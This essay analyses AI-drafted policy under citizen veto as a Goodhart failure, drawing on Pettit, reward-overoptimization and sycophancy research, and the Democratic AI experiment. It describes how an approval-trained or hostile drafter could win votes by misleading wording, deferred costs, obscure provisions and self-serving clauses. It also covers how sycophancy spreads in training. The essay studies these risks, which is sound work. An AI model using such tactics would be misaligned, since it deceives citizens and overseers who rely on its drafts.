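# Drafting Policy to Win Citizen Approval as a Goodhart Failure

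## Citizen review as a measure of public benefit

Citizen review is a procedure in which citizens approve or reject a policy that they did not write. The familiar form is a referendum, in which voters choose yes or no on finished wording. The drafter is normally a legislature, a ministry or a campaign group, but it could also be an AI system. Suppose that an AI writes all the policy and that nothing takes effect until citizens approve it.

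Citizens have the last word on a draft policy, but their approval measures how good the draft looked when they read it. Public benefit is how much a policy improves the lives of those it affects, counting harms and benefits that arrive later. Approval is at best a proxy for public benefit, which is harder to measure. If developers train the drafter to win approval, or officials generate a thousand drafts and put forward the one with the best predicted vote, the drafts will become more likely to pass but may not become better for the people who live under them. The pressure to pass can itself make approval a worse measure of public benefit, which is the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes.

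### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the fullest account of how people can control laws without writing them. His book *Republicanism* (1997) sets out the underlying theory, and *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), a chapter in a volume edited by Ian Shapiro and Stephen Macedo, applies it to democratic institutions. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) compares the idea to a newspaper, with elected representatives as the writers of the law and citizens as its editors.

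On this view, elections are only half of democracy. Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, observes that few people would call a regime democratic, even if its elections were clean, if nobody in it could contest what the government did, for instance through a viable opposition or independent courts. Candidates competing for votes have a reason to search for policies that the public would support, so elections guard against false negatives, which are good options that everyone overlooks. Contestation guards against false positives, which are policies that pass as serving the common interest but serve only a faction. A majority can get such a policy through by outvoting everyone else, and an elite can do so by hiding its dealings.

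Pettit distinguishes three kinds of control that an editor has over a writer:

- Virtual control exists even when the editor changes nothing, because she could have stepped in and chose not to.
- Inhibitory control works through anticipation: the writer guesses what the editor will object to and leaves it out.
- Interventional control is the visible kind, in which the editor rejects the piece, amends it or negotiates a revision.

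All this protects a particular kind of freedom. For a republican in Pettit's sense, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that other person is kind. The practical upshot of Pettit's argument, according to White (2014) in *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger*, is that democratic institutions must be open to contestation to secure this kind of freedom. The condition is demanding. In a passage of *Republicanism* quoted in *Republican policing from consent to contestation*, interference stops being arbitrary only when the person subject to it can "effectively contest" it and make it answer to her own interests and ideas.

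A veto over an AI drafter reproduces only part of Pettit's model. His editors can amend and negotiate, and they can appeal to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen after a law is in force. Reviewers in the AI arrangement can only say yes or no, once. His authors also have to win elections, so editing is a second check on them, but nobody elects the AI, so the review is the only check. Pettit would probably not have endorsed this arrangement, since he dismisses government by plebiscite as infeasible and thinks it would be hostile to deliberation.

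Inhibitory control is the part of the arrangement most likely to go wrong. A reporter who expects her editor to strike out an unsupported claim can find support for it, or she can move it deep into the story, where a tired editor will miss it. Either way, the story gets printed. Pettit's account assumes that anticipating the editor mostly improves the copy. That may be a fair assumption for human authors facing opponents, journalists and courts, but it is much less obvious for a drafter whose training rewards only passing review.

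### AI in lawmaking in late 2026

Legislators already use AI to help write bills, and a few have said so. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) names three in the United States. Clyde Vanel, a New York assemblyman, disclosed in 2023 that he had used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, said the same year that he had used ChatGPT for portions of federal legislation. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes.

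Elsewhere, lawmakers and officials mostly use AI for tasks other than writing the law itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a British government tool that sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has tested AI for first drafts of the clause-by-clause notes that explain a bill. Many people read these notes instead of the bill, so whoever writes them has some influence over how readers see it.

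According to NPR, the company FiscalNote sells a platform that helps draft bills and forecasts how likely bills are to pass. The forecasts concern passage through a legislature, and nothing suggests that customers use them to choose between wordings. Still, someone who wanted to select drafts by their predicted approval would need a drafting tool and a predictor of approval, and this platform already combines the two.

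Ballot initiatives, in which citizens or campaign groups put a proposed law directly to voters, are the closest existing thing to pure citizen review. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out that most ballot measures put a precisely worded proposal to a yes-or-no vote. A popular idea can fail because the wording is slightly off, and its sponsors may then wait years for another attempt, so they have good reason to care about wording. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, reports that political players and advocacy groups are using AI to draft initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. His main example is a fictional scenario set in 2029, in which a single AI system does all three jobs for a measure on mass deportation, and the measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. The scenario is not evidence, but current models can do each of the steps it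 describes.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses and then voter approval. It would allow AI for research and analysis, but would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human judgment. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that this had happened. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. The ban would be hard to apply to a law that a machine wrote and voters then approved, because the machine would have made most of the choices but people would have made the final one.

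No government has yet put an AI in charge of drafting policy and left its citizens only a veto. Human legislators already rely on others for drafting, since staff members write much legislation and lobbyists often supply text that lawmakers adopt with few changes.

### Why approval is only a proxy

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Statistical work had suggested a stable link between interest rates and the quantity of money, but the link broke down in the early 1970s, after the authorities had begun to rely on it. Goodhart concluded more generally that such a regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target,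 it ceases to be a good measure."

School tests are the standard everyday example. A mathematics test covers a small sample of what pupils should know. If nobody prepares for the test specifically, pupils who do well on the sample usually know the rest. Once a school's reputation depends on the scores, teachers drill the kinds of question that come up, scores rise, and a high score becomes weaker evidence that a pupil knows mathematics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, which uses the same example, argues that machines make the problem worse. People are not very single-minded and often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score, but nothing similar restrains a model in training. This is a difference in optimization pressure, which is how strongly training, or choice among many candidates, pushes toward a high score.

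Citizen approval of a policy, like a test score, is based on only a sample of what matters. Reviewers read a text, but the policy in practice is what happens when officials, firms and households respond to that text. Reviewers also have little time, and a voter with a job and six measures on the ballot will often read only the official summary. They decide before any of the effects have occurred, so they are making a forecast even if it does not feel like one.

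A misleading summary alone kept a proposed initiative off the Massachusetts ballot in 2026. The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* recounts that the state's attorney general prepared a summary stating that the initiative would leave the long-term capital-gains tax rate unchanged. Opponents sued, arguing that the measure would cut that rate too. In June the state's highest court agreed that the summary was unfair, calling the statement "significantly misleading and likely to influence voters". The court could catch the mistake because the misstatement was a checkable sentence about a tax rate and somebody had a motive to sue.

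Evaluation error is the difference between how good a draft looks to its reviewers and how good it is. Some error is unavoidable, and random error does limited harm, since only a few good policies fail and a few bad ones pass. Error does more harm when drafts are selected for predicted approval. A draft can rank first because it is good or because reviewers overrate it, so anyone who always picks the top draft will collect overrated drafts along with good ones. This effect has an exact mathematical form.

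A drafter under pressure to win approval can exploit reviewers' errors in at least three ways. It can word a policy to seem more attractive than its contents warrant. It can defer costs, so that the benefits are visible at the time of the vote and the costs fall years later, often on other people. It can rely on provisions that are hard to evaluate, so that reviewers judge the parts they understand and approve the part that matters without scrutiny. None of these requires an intention to deceive. Training that rewards approval will reinforce whatever wins it, so a drafter could end up using all three without planning to.

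Human politicians have long exploited these weaknesses. Pettit recalls the 1988 American presidential campaign, when George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a terrible crime committed by a prisoner on furlough from a state prison. Massachusetts's crime figures compared well with those of other states, but this one vivid case outweighed them, and Dukakis arguably lost the initiative in the election over it. Pettit also imagines a referendum on legalising prostitution. He thinks voters would compare the consequences if they had to choose between a regulated trade and a criminal one, but a question about legalisation invites them to register a moral stand, and many will vote no even if regulation would leave everyone safer. He describes taking the high moral ground on drugs as "good politics but not necessarily good government".

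As part of his remedy, he recommends deliberative polls, a method from the political scientist James Fishkin in which a random sample of perhaps three hundred people studies and discusses an issue before giving an opinion. These polls would reduce errors caused by haste and ignorance. They would help less with the third difficulty, because participants would still be judging a policy before it had taken effect.

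### The objection from consent

Many democrats would object to calling citizen approval a "proxy" for public benefit. They would say that when a town votes for a park instead of a car park, the vote settles the matter. This is partly because consent is valuable for its own sake, since people can reasonably prefer a mediocre law they agreed to over a better one imposed on them. It is also partly because citizens have a say in what counts as a benefit. A popular conception of democracy, which Pettit describes and rejects, goes further. It treats democracy as the means by which a people asserts its collective will, with the referendum as the primary instrument. If that is right, there is nothing independent of the vote for it to mismeasure.

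Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a more careful version of this argument in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They study software that tries to work out what a group of people collectively thinks, and they argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that elicits it. The setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and polls, algorithms and language models each build in assumptions about what makes a result representative. On their account, some representations of what the public wants are better than others, but none can be checked against an independent public will.

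Much of this is correct, and it limits what can count as a Goodhart failure. Voters who knowingly accept higher taxes for a quieter town have not made an error, whatever a growth model predicts. So a gap between the vote and an expert's estimate of welfare does not by itself show that the review went wrong.

But the objection holds only if people have some idea of what they are consenting to. If a surgeon hides the main risk of an operation, hardly anyone thinks the patient's signature authorizes it as it normally would. A vote won through concealment likewise loses much of its value, though perhaps not all of it, since the voters could have refused and can still refuse next time. This suggests asking whether the reviewers would have approved the draft if they had understood what it would do. The answer is often hard to know, but the test applies the citizens' own standard and does not require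 anyone to settle what human welfare consists of.

Deferred burdens are another problem for the objection. They often fall on people who were children or lived elsewhere at the time of the vote, and voters cannot consent on their behalf.

The argument that procedures shape preferences also weakens the case for the AI arrangement more than it supports it. If the setting of a decision partly determines what people want, a drafter that writes the question, the summary and the supporting arguments helps set the standard by which people judge its work. Revel and Pénigaud themselves warn against letting AI-generated statements of collective opinion make binding decisions or using them to justify political outcomes after the fact.

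### The same structure in language models

Developers already train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Because these ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Much like citizens reviewing a draft policy, the raters judge the text, often quickly, before anyone has acted on it. A known side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Research on sycophancy is the closest available thing to direct evidence of how a drafter trained on approval would behave.

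How much such a drafter could get away with would also depend on what happens after a rejection and whether voters have a rival draft. The simplest model holds both fixed.

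## What selecting drafts for approval does to their quality

Suppose that a town has a single drafter and no rival proposals, and that a rejection simply leaves the existing law in place. The drafter can write many versions of a policy but submits only one. Let B stand for a version's public benefit, E for the reviewers' evaluation error, and A for how good the version looks to them:

A = B + E

The equation is true by definition. Its predictions depend on how B and E vary across the versions and on how hard the drafter, or whoever runs it, searches for a high A.

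### Choosing the best-looking draft

In the mildest case, benefits and errors are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, so reviewers overrate good drafts as often as bad ones. All quantities are measured from the average draft, in standard deviations of benefit, so a draft with B = 1 is better than about five drafts out of six.

Benefit (B) and error (E) contribute equally to differences in how good drafts look, so a draft that looks 3 units better than average is, on average, 1.5 units better. If their spreads differ, the real share of the apparent gain is Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(E)), where Var is the variance (the standard deviation squared). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same formula for language models trained against an imperfect score.

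If the drafter writes ten versions and submits the one that looks best, that version will on average look 2.18 units better than a typical draft and actually be 1.09 units better. With 1,000 versions, these figures rise to 4.58 and 2.29. Half of the apparent gain is error in both cases, but the citizens still do much better than they would with a random draft. Reviewers who made no errors would on average choose a draft 3.24 units better than typical from the same thousand.

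Selection helps even when the reviewers are poor judges. If their errors have three times the spread of the benefits, only a tenth of the apparent gain is real, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is still about one unit better than average. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant concludes that someone who faces only this problem should still choose the option with the highest score, but expect its true value to be lower than its score.

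The overstatement comes entirely from picking the top draft, with no intent to deceive, and it grows with the number of drafts. A voter who has spent years judging proposals picked from three drafts may have learned to discount them by about 0.6 units. When an AI starts writing a thousand drafts for each proposal, she should discount them by 2.3 units.

### When more selection makes drafts worse

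An imperfect measure need not cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case. If reviewers overrate every draft by the same amount, their ranking is still correct, so no amount of selection can do harm. Harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the drafts that selection favours.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how that can happen. A text generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, each appearing 49 percent of the time. One has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a true quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has a true quality of only 0.4, but its superficial appeal raises its score to 0.64. Anyone who checked the scores against ordinary outputs would trust them, because the better common output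 scores higher than the mediocre one and the third rarely appears.

Suppose the outputs are draft policies and an official submits the highest-scoring of several. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one draft to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with a hundred, because by then the official has probably found the bad draft. The scoring stays the same throughout, so the change in quality comes only from the number of drafts considered.

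The same thing can happen with continuous errors, depending on how common very large ones are. Extreme values quickly become rare enough to ignore in a normal distribution, but they stay common enough to dominate in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure that equals a goal plus an independent error, as in the A = B + E model. They keep only the options with the highest measured values and examine how the goal changes as the cutoff gets stricter.

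With normal errors, selection does little harm. With a goal confined between 0 and 1 and power-law errors, the average goal rises at first as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply to the level of a random option. At that point a very high score is almost always the result of one huge error, so it carries no information about the goal. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal in this setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it can be counterproductive to keep fewer than the top 49 percent of options. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would take a correlation of about 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the very top.

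Nobody has settled empirically which of these describes public policy. Most drafts on bus fares or library hours probably have modest effects and modest errors. But a state guarantee of bank debts may cost nothing for twenty years and then cost a tenth of national income. Voters' impressions of the guarantee will stay within a fairly narrow range whatever it ends up costing, so their error could be about as large as the disaster itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate more generally that when the measure has no extreme values but the goal does, the long tail of overestimates is roughly the goal's own tail of bad outcomes.

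Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible results of ever stricter selection into four:

- No Goodhart effect: the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.
- Benign: the measure becomes uninformative among the top options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. The normal case above is of this kind.
- Weak: the goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, however strict the selection.
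- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any stretch in which further selection lowers the goal.

Their main results assume that errors are independent of benefit, which is the assumption most likely to fail when a drafter can shape its own drafts. Suppose the drafter can move ten million dollars of a project's cost from the first year to the twelfth, and the added interest leaves the town worse off even after a reasonable discount for the delay. The change lowers B, but it raises A if reviewers look mainly at the first few years. A drafter with many such options will produce a range of drafts in which the worse ones are also more overrated.

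If errors rise enough as benefits fall, selection does harm even when every distribution is normal. This happens when each unit of lost benefit comes with more than one unit of extra error on average. Suppose benefits have a standard deviation of one unit, errors have a standard deviation of two, and each unit of lost benefit comes with an average of 1.6 units of extra error. The best-looking of ten drafts is then about 0.7 units worse than a random draft, and the best-looking of 1,000 is about 1.45 units worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that correlated normal errors are benign if benefits vary more than errors do, but this example doesn't meet that condition.

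Selecting drafts for approval can lower their quality even when people's errors in judging them are unbiased. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, people judge options of every quality correctly on average, and their errors have the same variance. The errors differ only in their tails, which are heavier for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit.

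### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Garrabrant's post distinguished four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out more formally.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a measure also selects for the error in it. A council that picks the bus timetable with the highest passenger forecast out of fifty will tend to pick one whose forecast was too high. This happens whenever a measure is inexact. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that such error is unavoidable and beside the point of Goodhart's law, which is supposed to be about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection seems fair as a matter of wording, but the effect still misleads people who take the winning forecast at face value.

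**Extremal** failure occurs when strong selection reaches options unlike those for which the measure proved reliable. Among ordinary bills, the short and plain ones may well be better, because their authors knew what they wanted. But the shortest bill of all is a single sentence that lets the minister decide everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes abruptly. The example with the rare bad draft is an extremal failure.

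**Causal Goodhart** can occur when a feature goes along with quality without producing it. Suppose bills with a long section on public consultation tend to be better because their sponsors did consult people. A drafter that adds such a section without consulting anyone raises the score without improving the policy. Garrabrant observes that this failure disappears when someone only chooses among existing options and does not intervene to change the measure. A council choosing among finished drafts therefore avoids it, but an AI that keeps revising one draft until the predicted vote improves is exposed to it.

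In **adversarial** Goodhart, someone with a different goal learns what the measure rewards and exploits it. For example, a contractor who wants a toll-road concession learns that reviewers compare construction prices, so he offers a low price and adds a clause that makes the town compensate him if traffic is lower than expected. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the measure secret can help against adversaries of ordinary intelligence. Secrecy is little help in a public vote, since anyone can poll the voters.

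In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that made the rise and fall of true quality familiar. Because human ratings were expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to predict its scores, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best-scoring of many answers. Larger reward models and more training data led to better final results.

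Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. They did not expect to see adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the pattern might not hold for more capable ones. They also noted that their experiment left out a second gap, between what raters choose and what they want. In citizen review, E is the similar gap between the verdict and the benefit. Separate evidence is needed on how approval fails to track benefit, because their curve only describes how a predictor of approval fails to predict approval.

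### How a feature spreads through the drafts

So far the drafter has produced drafts from a fixed range, but training changes that range. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard form of RLHF, in which the model maximizes reward but is penalized for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A high β means that the penalty is weak and the model can move a long way towards high-scoring answers.

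Take any feature of a draft, such as whether it defers costs, and score it 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first theorem gives the change in how often the feature appears:

change in frequency = Cov(feature, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both the covariance and the average are taken under the model before training. The feature becomes more common exactly when it has positive covariance with the exponentially weighted reward. This holds whether or not the feature causes the reward, and whether or not anybody wanted the feature.

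For example, suppose that 20 percent of an untrained drafter's proposals defer costs, that deferral adds 1 to the approval score, that the proposals are otherwise equal, and that β = 2. Each proposal that defers costs gets a weight of e², or about 7.39, and each of the others gets a weight of 1. The new share of proposals that defer costs is 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8), or about 65 percent. With β = 4 it would be 93 percent. If only 1 percent of the original proposals deferred costs, the share would reach just 7 percent at β = 2, and if none did, it would stay at zero.

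A second theorem shows that under weak pressure, a feature spreads if drafts that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure the average can mislead, because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight. Suppose that voters usually recognise deferral, so that 95 percent of deferring drafts score 1 point lower than the rest, but the other 5 percent are skilful enough to score 3 points higher. Deferring drafts then score lower on average, and at β = 0.5 their share falls from 20 percent to about 17 percent. At β = 2, however, it rises to about 84 percent. A pilot project with weak selection pressure could therefore show voters rejecting deferral even though full-scale training would make it dominant.

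Picking the best of N drafts follows a similar rule, but uses each draft's rank instead of its exponential weight. If the drafts differ only in whether they defer costs, an official who picks the highest-scoring of ten will submit one that defers costs 89 percent of the time, because that is how often the ten include at least one such draft.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy. They took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer and used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of many responses then made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as predicted. The decrease on the rest means that selecting for approval improves drafts wherever reviewers reliably prefer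 the better option.

Rewarding the right thing does not fully protect quality either. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that traits spread during training according to the Price equation, an equation of the same covariance form that biologists use to describe natural selection. They trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the hints were right 50 percent of the time, one of three trained models ended up following almost every wrong hint. At both 75 and 90 percent, two of three did. Models trained with hints that were right a quarter of the time or less did not. By analogy, a drafter rewarded for its policies' actual benefits could still learn to go along with whatever citizens suggest, if the citizens in its training cases were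 usually right.

### Three drafters facing the same vote

Drafters with different goals can all submit drafts that pass the review, so a record of successful votes doesn't show which goal a drafter has. One drafter might maximize its chance of passing. Another might choose whichever draft most benefits the public among those that would pass. A third might choose from the same drafts to serve some other goal, such as a supplier's profit or its own influence.

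Their results can be very different. In this example, each of them receives the same 1,000 drafts, with normal, independent errors that have the same spread as the benefits. The first submits the draft that looks best. The second and third know the true benefits, and the third is as hostile as possible, so it wants the worst policy it can get approved. The average benefits are as follows.

| Drafter | Reviewers pass anything that looks better than average | Reviewers pass only what looks better than 99 percent of drafts |
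|---|---|---|
| Maximizes approval | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Maximizes benefit subject to passing | 3.2 | about 3.0 |
| Minimizes benefit subject to passing | about −1.8 | about 0.7 |

The veto barely lowers the quality of the second drafter's policy, because a very good policy seldom looks worse than average. It affects the hostile drafter much more. Without review, that drafter would impose a policy 3.2 units worse than average, but under strict review even the worst policy it can get approved is somewhat better than average. This is an argument for citizen review that does not require citizens to be good judges, but it depends on how many drafts the hostile drafter can search. With a million drafts instead of a thousand, that drafter can get strict reviewers to approve a policy about one unit worse than average.

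A pass/fail vote also changes how hard each drafter tries to make its draft appealing. Suppose that a majority is enough and that forecasts of the vote are typically off by three percentage points. A draft forecast at 53 percent passes about 84 percent of the time, and one forecast at 60 percent passes more than 99.9 percent of the time. Beyond that, the first drafter gains almost nothing by making its draft more appealing. It might settle for any safe draft, which would exploit the reviewers' errors less but also reduce the useful selection that produced the 2.3 in the table. If its developers reward it for its share of the vote, and not just for winning, it still gains from making a safe draft more appealing.

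For the second drafter, the threshold matters only when the best policy would fail. It then has to either pander, by proposing what reviewers already believe is best when it has reason to think something else is better, or make the better policy more appealing. It could do the latter by explaining the policy well or by hiding its drawbacks, so even a drafter with good intentions may write a dishonest draft.

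The third drafter uses any approval above the threshold to add provisions that serve its own purpose. If a popular tax cut would pass with 70 percent, the drafter can add such provisions until forecast approval drops to just above the safe margin. If it can also make citizens misjudge the policy, through wording or by deferring costs, their review may not constrain the policy at all.

Requiring a larger majority works well in the table, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the benefit of a stricter threshold depends on the tails of the error and quality distributions. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the options that pass rises without limit as the threshold does. If errors have much heavier tails than quality, the average falls back to that of a random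 option, so an extremely strict test is no better than no test. They examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too but does not establish it. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

It is hard to say which of the three drafters a training process would produce, because training on approval rewards all of them equally as long as their drafts are approved. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours explicit reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit that works in one kind of task may fail in another. If so, a drafter trained on many kinds of policy and reviewer would be more likely to aim at approval itself.

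### Where the pressure comes from

Real votes are too few to train a drafter on. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, and no country holds 2,000 referendums in a decade. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a more general limit. In their model, the gain from training cannot exceed

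σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is how far training may move the model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Votes probably have a low p, since a referendum on pensions says little about water rights. If p is 1 percent, a hundred votes allow a gain of at most about 1.5 standard deviations, and it would take 4,000 votes to double that ceiling. Strong optimization pressure must therefore come from something cheaper than votes, and there are at least four candidates.

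A developer could simulate citizens by asking a language model to answer as thousands of different voters and compare pairs of drafts, collecting a million verdicts overnight. This adds another proxy, because the drafter is now optimizing predicted approval, which may differ from actual approval, just as actual approval may differ from benefit. If real citizens reject a draft that the simulated ones loved, the developer will learn this from the vote and can fix the simulation, but the vote will not reveal whether real citizens are wrong about the draft. As the simulation improves, it will also reproduce voters' mistakes more accurately, so the drafter can learn to exploit them before anyone has voted.

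Choosing among drafts by predicted approval can also create pressure, even without training. A human official who asks for a thousand versions and submits the one with the highest predicted approval is selecting in the same way as the simplest model above, even if the AI that wrote them has no interest in the outcome.

Earlier training on human ratings is a third source. A general-purpose model may already tend to give agreeable answers before anyone asks it to write a law, although researchers dispute how much of that tendency comes from this stage of training. Later pressure compounds any such tendency. In the deferral example, two rounds of training at β = 2, the second starting from the result of the first, have the same effect as one round at β = 4 and raise the share of deferring drafts from 20 to 93 percent.

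Finally, governments may replace drafters whose proposals fail. If towns drop an AI supplier after a few lost votes and copy the choices of towns that win theirs, the remaining drafters will be those whose proposals pass, even if no individual drafter learns anything. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this kind of evolutionary selection as another way to put pressure on a measure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models it for AI agents as a population of copies that people keep or discard according to what the copies do. When all the copies face the same conditions, having many of them does not spread the risk, and a line of agents whose copies all make the same unrewarded choice dies out at once. For example, if a scandal turned voters everywhere against a necessary but unpopular kind of policy, a drafter that served five hundred towns and kept proposing that policy could lose all its contracts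 in the same season.

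## AI systems built to win votes and endorsement

The closest existing system to a drafter trained on votes is a neural network that shared out coins in an online game. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained the network to design a rule for dividing a common fund, and rewarded it only for the votes its rule was expected to win. They call the method Democratic AI. This was policy on a very small scale, since the players stood to earn only a few pounds each, but the network searched a large range of policies for the most popular one, and real people then voted on the result.

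### The investment game

Each game had four players and lasted ten rounds. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately chose how many coins to pay into the fund and kept the rest. The experimenters then multiplied the fund by 1.6 and returned it to the players under some rule.

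An equal split encourages free riding. If four players with 10 coins each contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. A player who keeps her coins while the others contribute still gets a quarter of the fund, so she ends with 22 and they each end with 12.

Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules:

- The strict egalitarian rule is the equal split. Contributions fell over the ten rounds as players learned to hold back.
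- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. Everyone gains by contributing, but the rich stay as far ahead as they began.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contribute, so giving 4 out of 4 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10.

The last of these can cost the richest player money. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 4 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows to 35.2 coins and each player gets 8.8, so the richest player would have done better to keep her 10. In the experiments, the richest players' contributions stayed flat under this rule, while the poorer players quickly learned to give more.

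### Training a rule to win votes

Training the network on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. Koster and colleagues instead built virtual players, which were small neural networks that had learned from pilot games with about 4,000 people to predict what a person would contribute next. The virtual players also voted. In the pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so the simulation used this formula:

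probability of voting for rule A over rule B = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R is the player's payout divided by her starting coins, summed over the ten rounds. For a player with 4 coins a round, 4 extra coins over the whole game raise the chance of winning her vote from 50 to about 80 percent. The same increase for the richest player takes 10 extra coins. A network built to win votes therefore gets more of them per coin from poorer players.

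Training ran for 10,000 steps with 2,048 simulated votes in each, or about 20 million votes. The network learned a version of the liberal egalitarian rule that punishes free riders. It pays players mainly by the fraction they contribute, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the rule they wanted in a final paid game.

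| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were 61 former players who had up to an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote they won. Compared with the AI, they responded less to what players contributed and gave poorer players too little credit for giving most of what they had. They had played only three full practice games, though, against the network's millions. (The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the AI's share in this contest as 63.3 percent.)

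The AI's rule did worst where inequality was greatest. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it won 43.5 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, although it had won 51.3 percent among the virtual players.

### The rule that paid the majority

The "rational" rival came from a network trained in the same way but with different virtual players. These players adjusted their contributions from round to round to raise their own returns, rather than imitating people. The network's model of voting was just as good, because these players voted by the same formula as the others, but its model of how people would respond to a rule was worse.

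When players started with unequal amounts, this network paid most of the fund to the three poorer of the four players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which shrank the fund and left everyone worse off, including the three players whose votes the rule seemed likely to win.

If the players had voted on a written description, this rule might well have won. It offered most of the money to three of the four voters, and it would fail because of how one player would react to it, rather than because of anything in the rule itself. Even after ten rounds of experience, the vote was fairly close. The rival took 47 percent of the votes in the two most unequal conditions, by the preprint's counts.

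### Why the votes were a good guide

Approval tracked benefit here largely because the voters had lived under both rules, so they were judging from experience rather than forecasting. They saw every player's contributions and payouts on screen after each round, and they knew from the end of the practice game that they would be voting.

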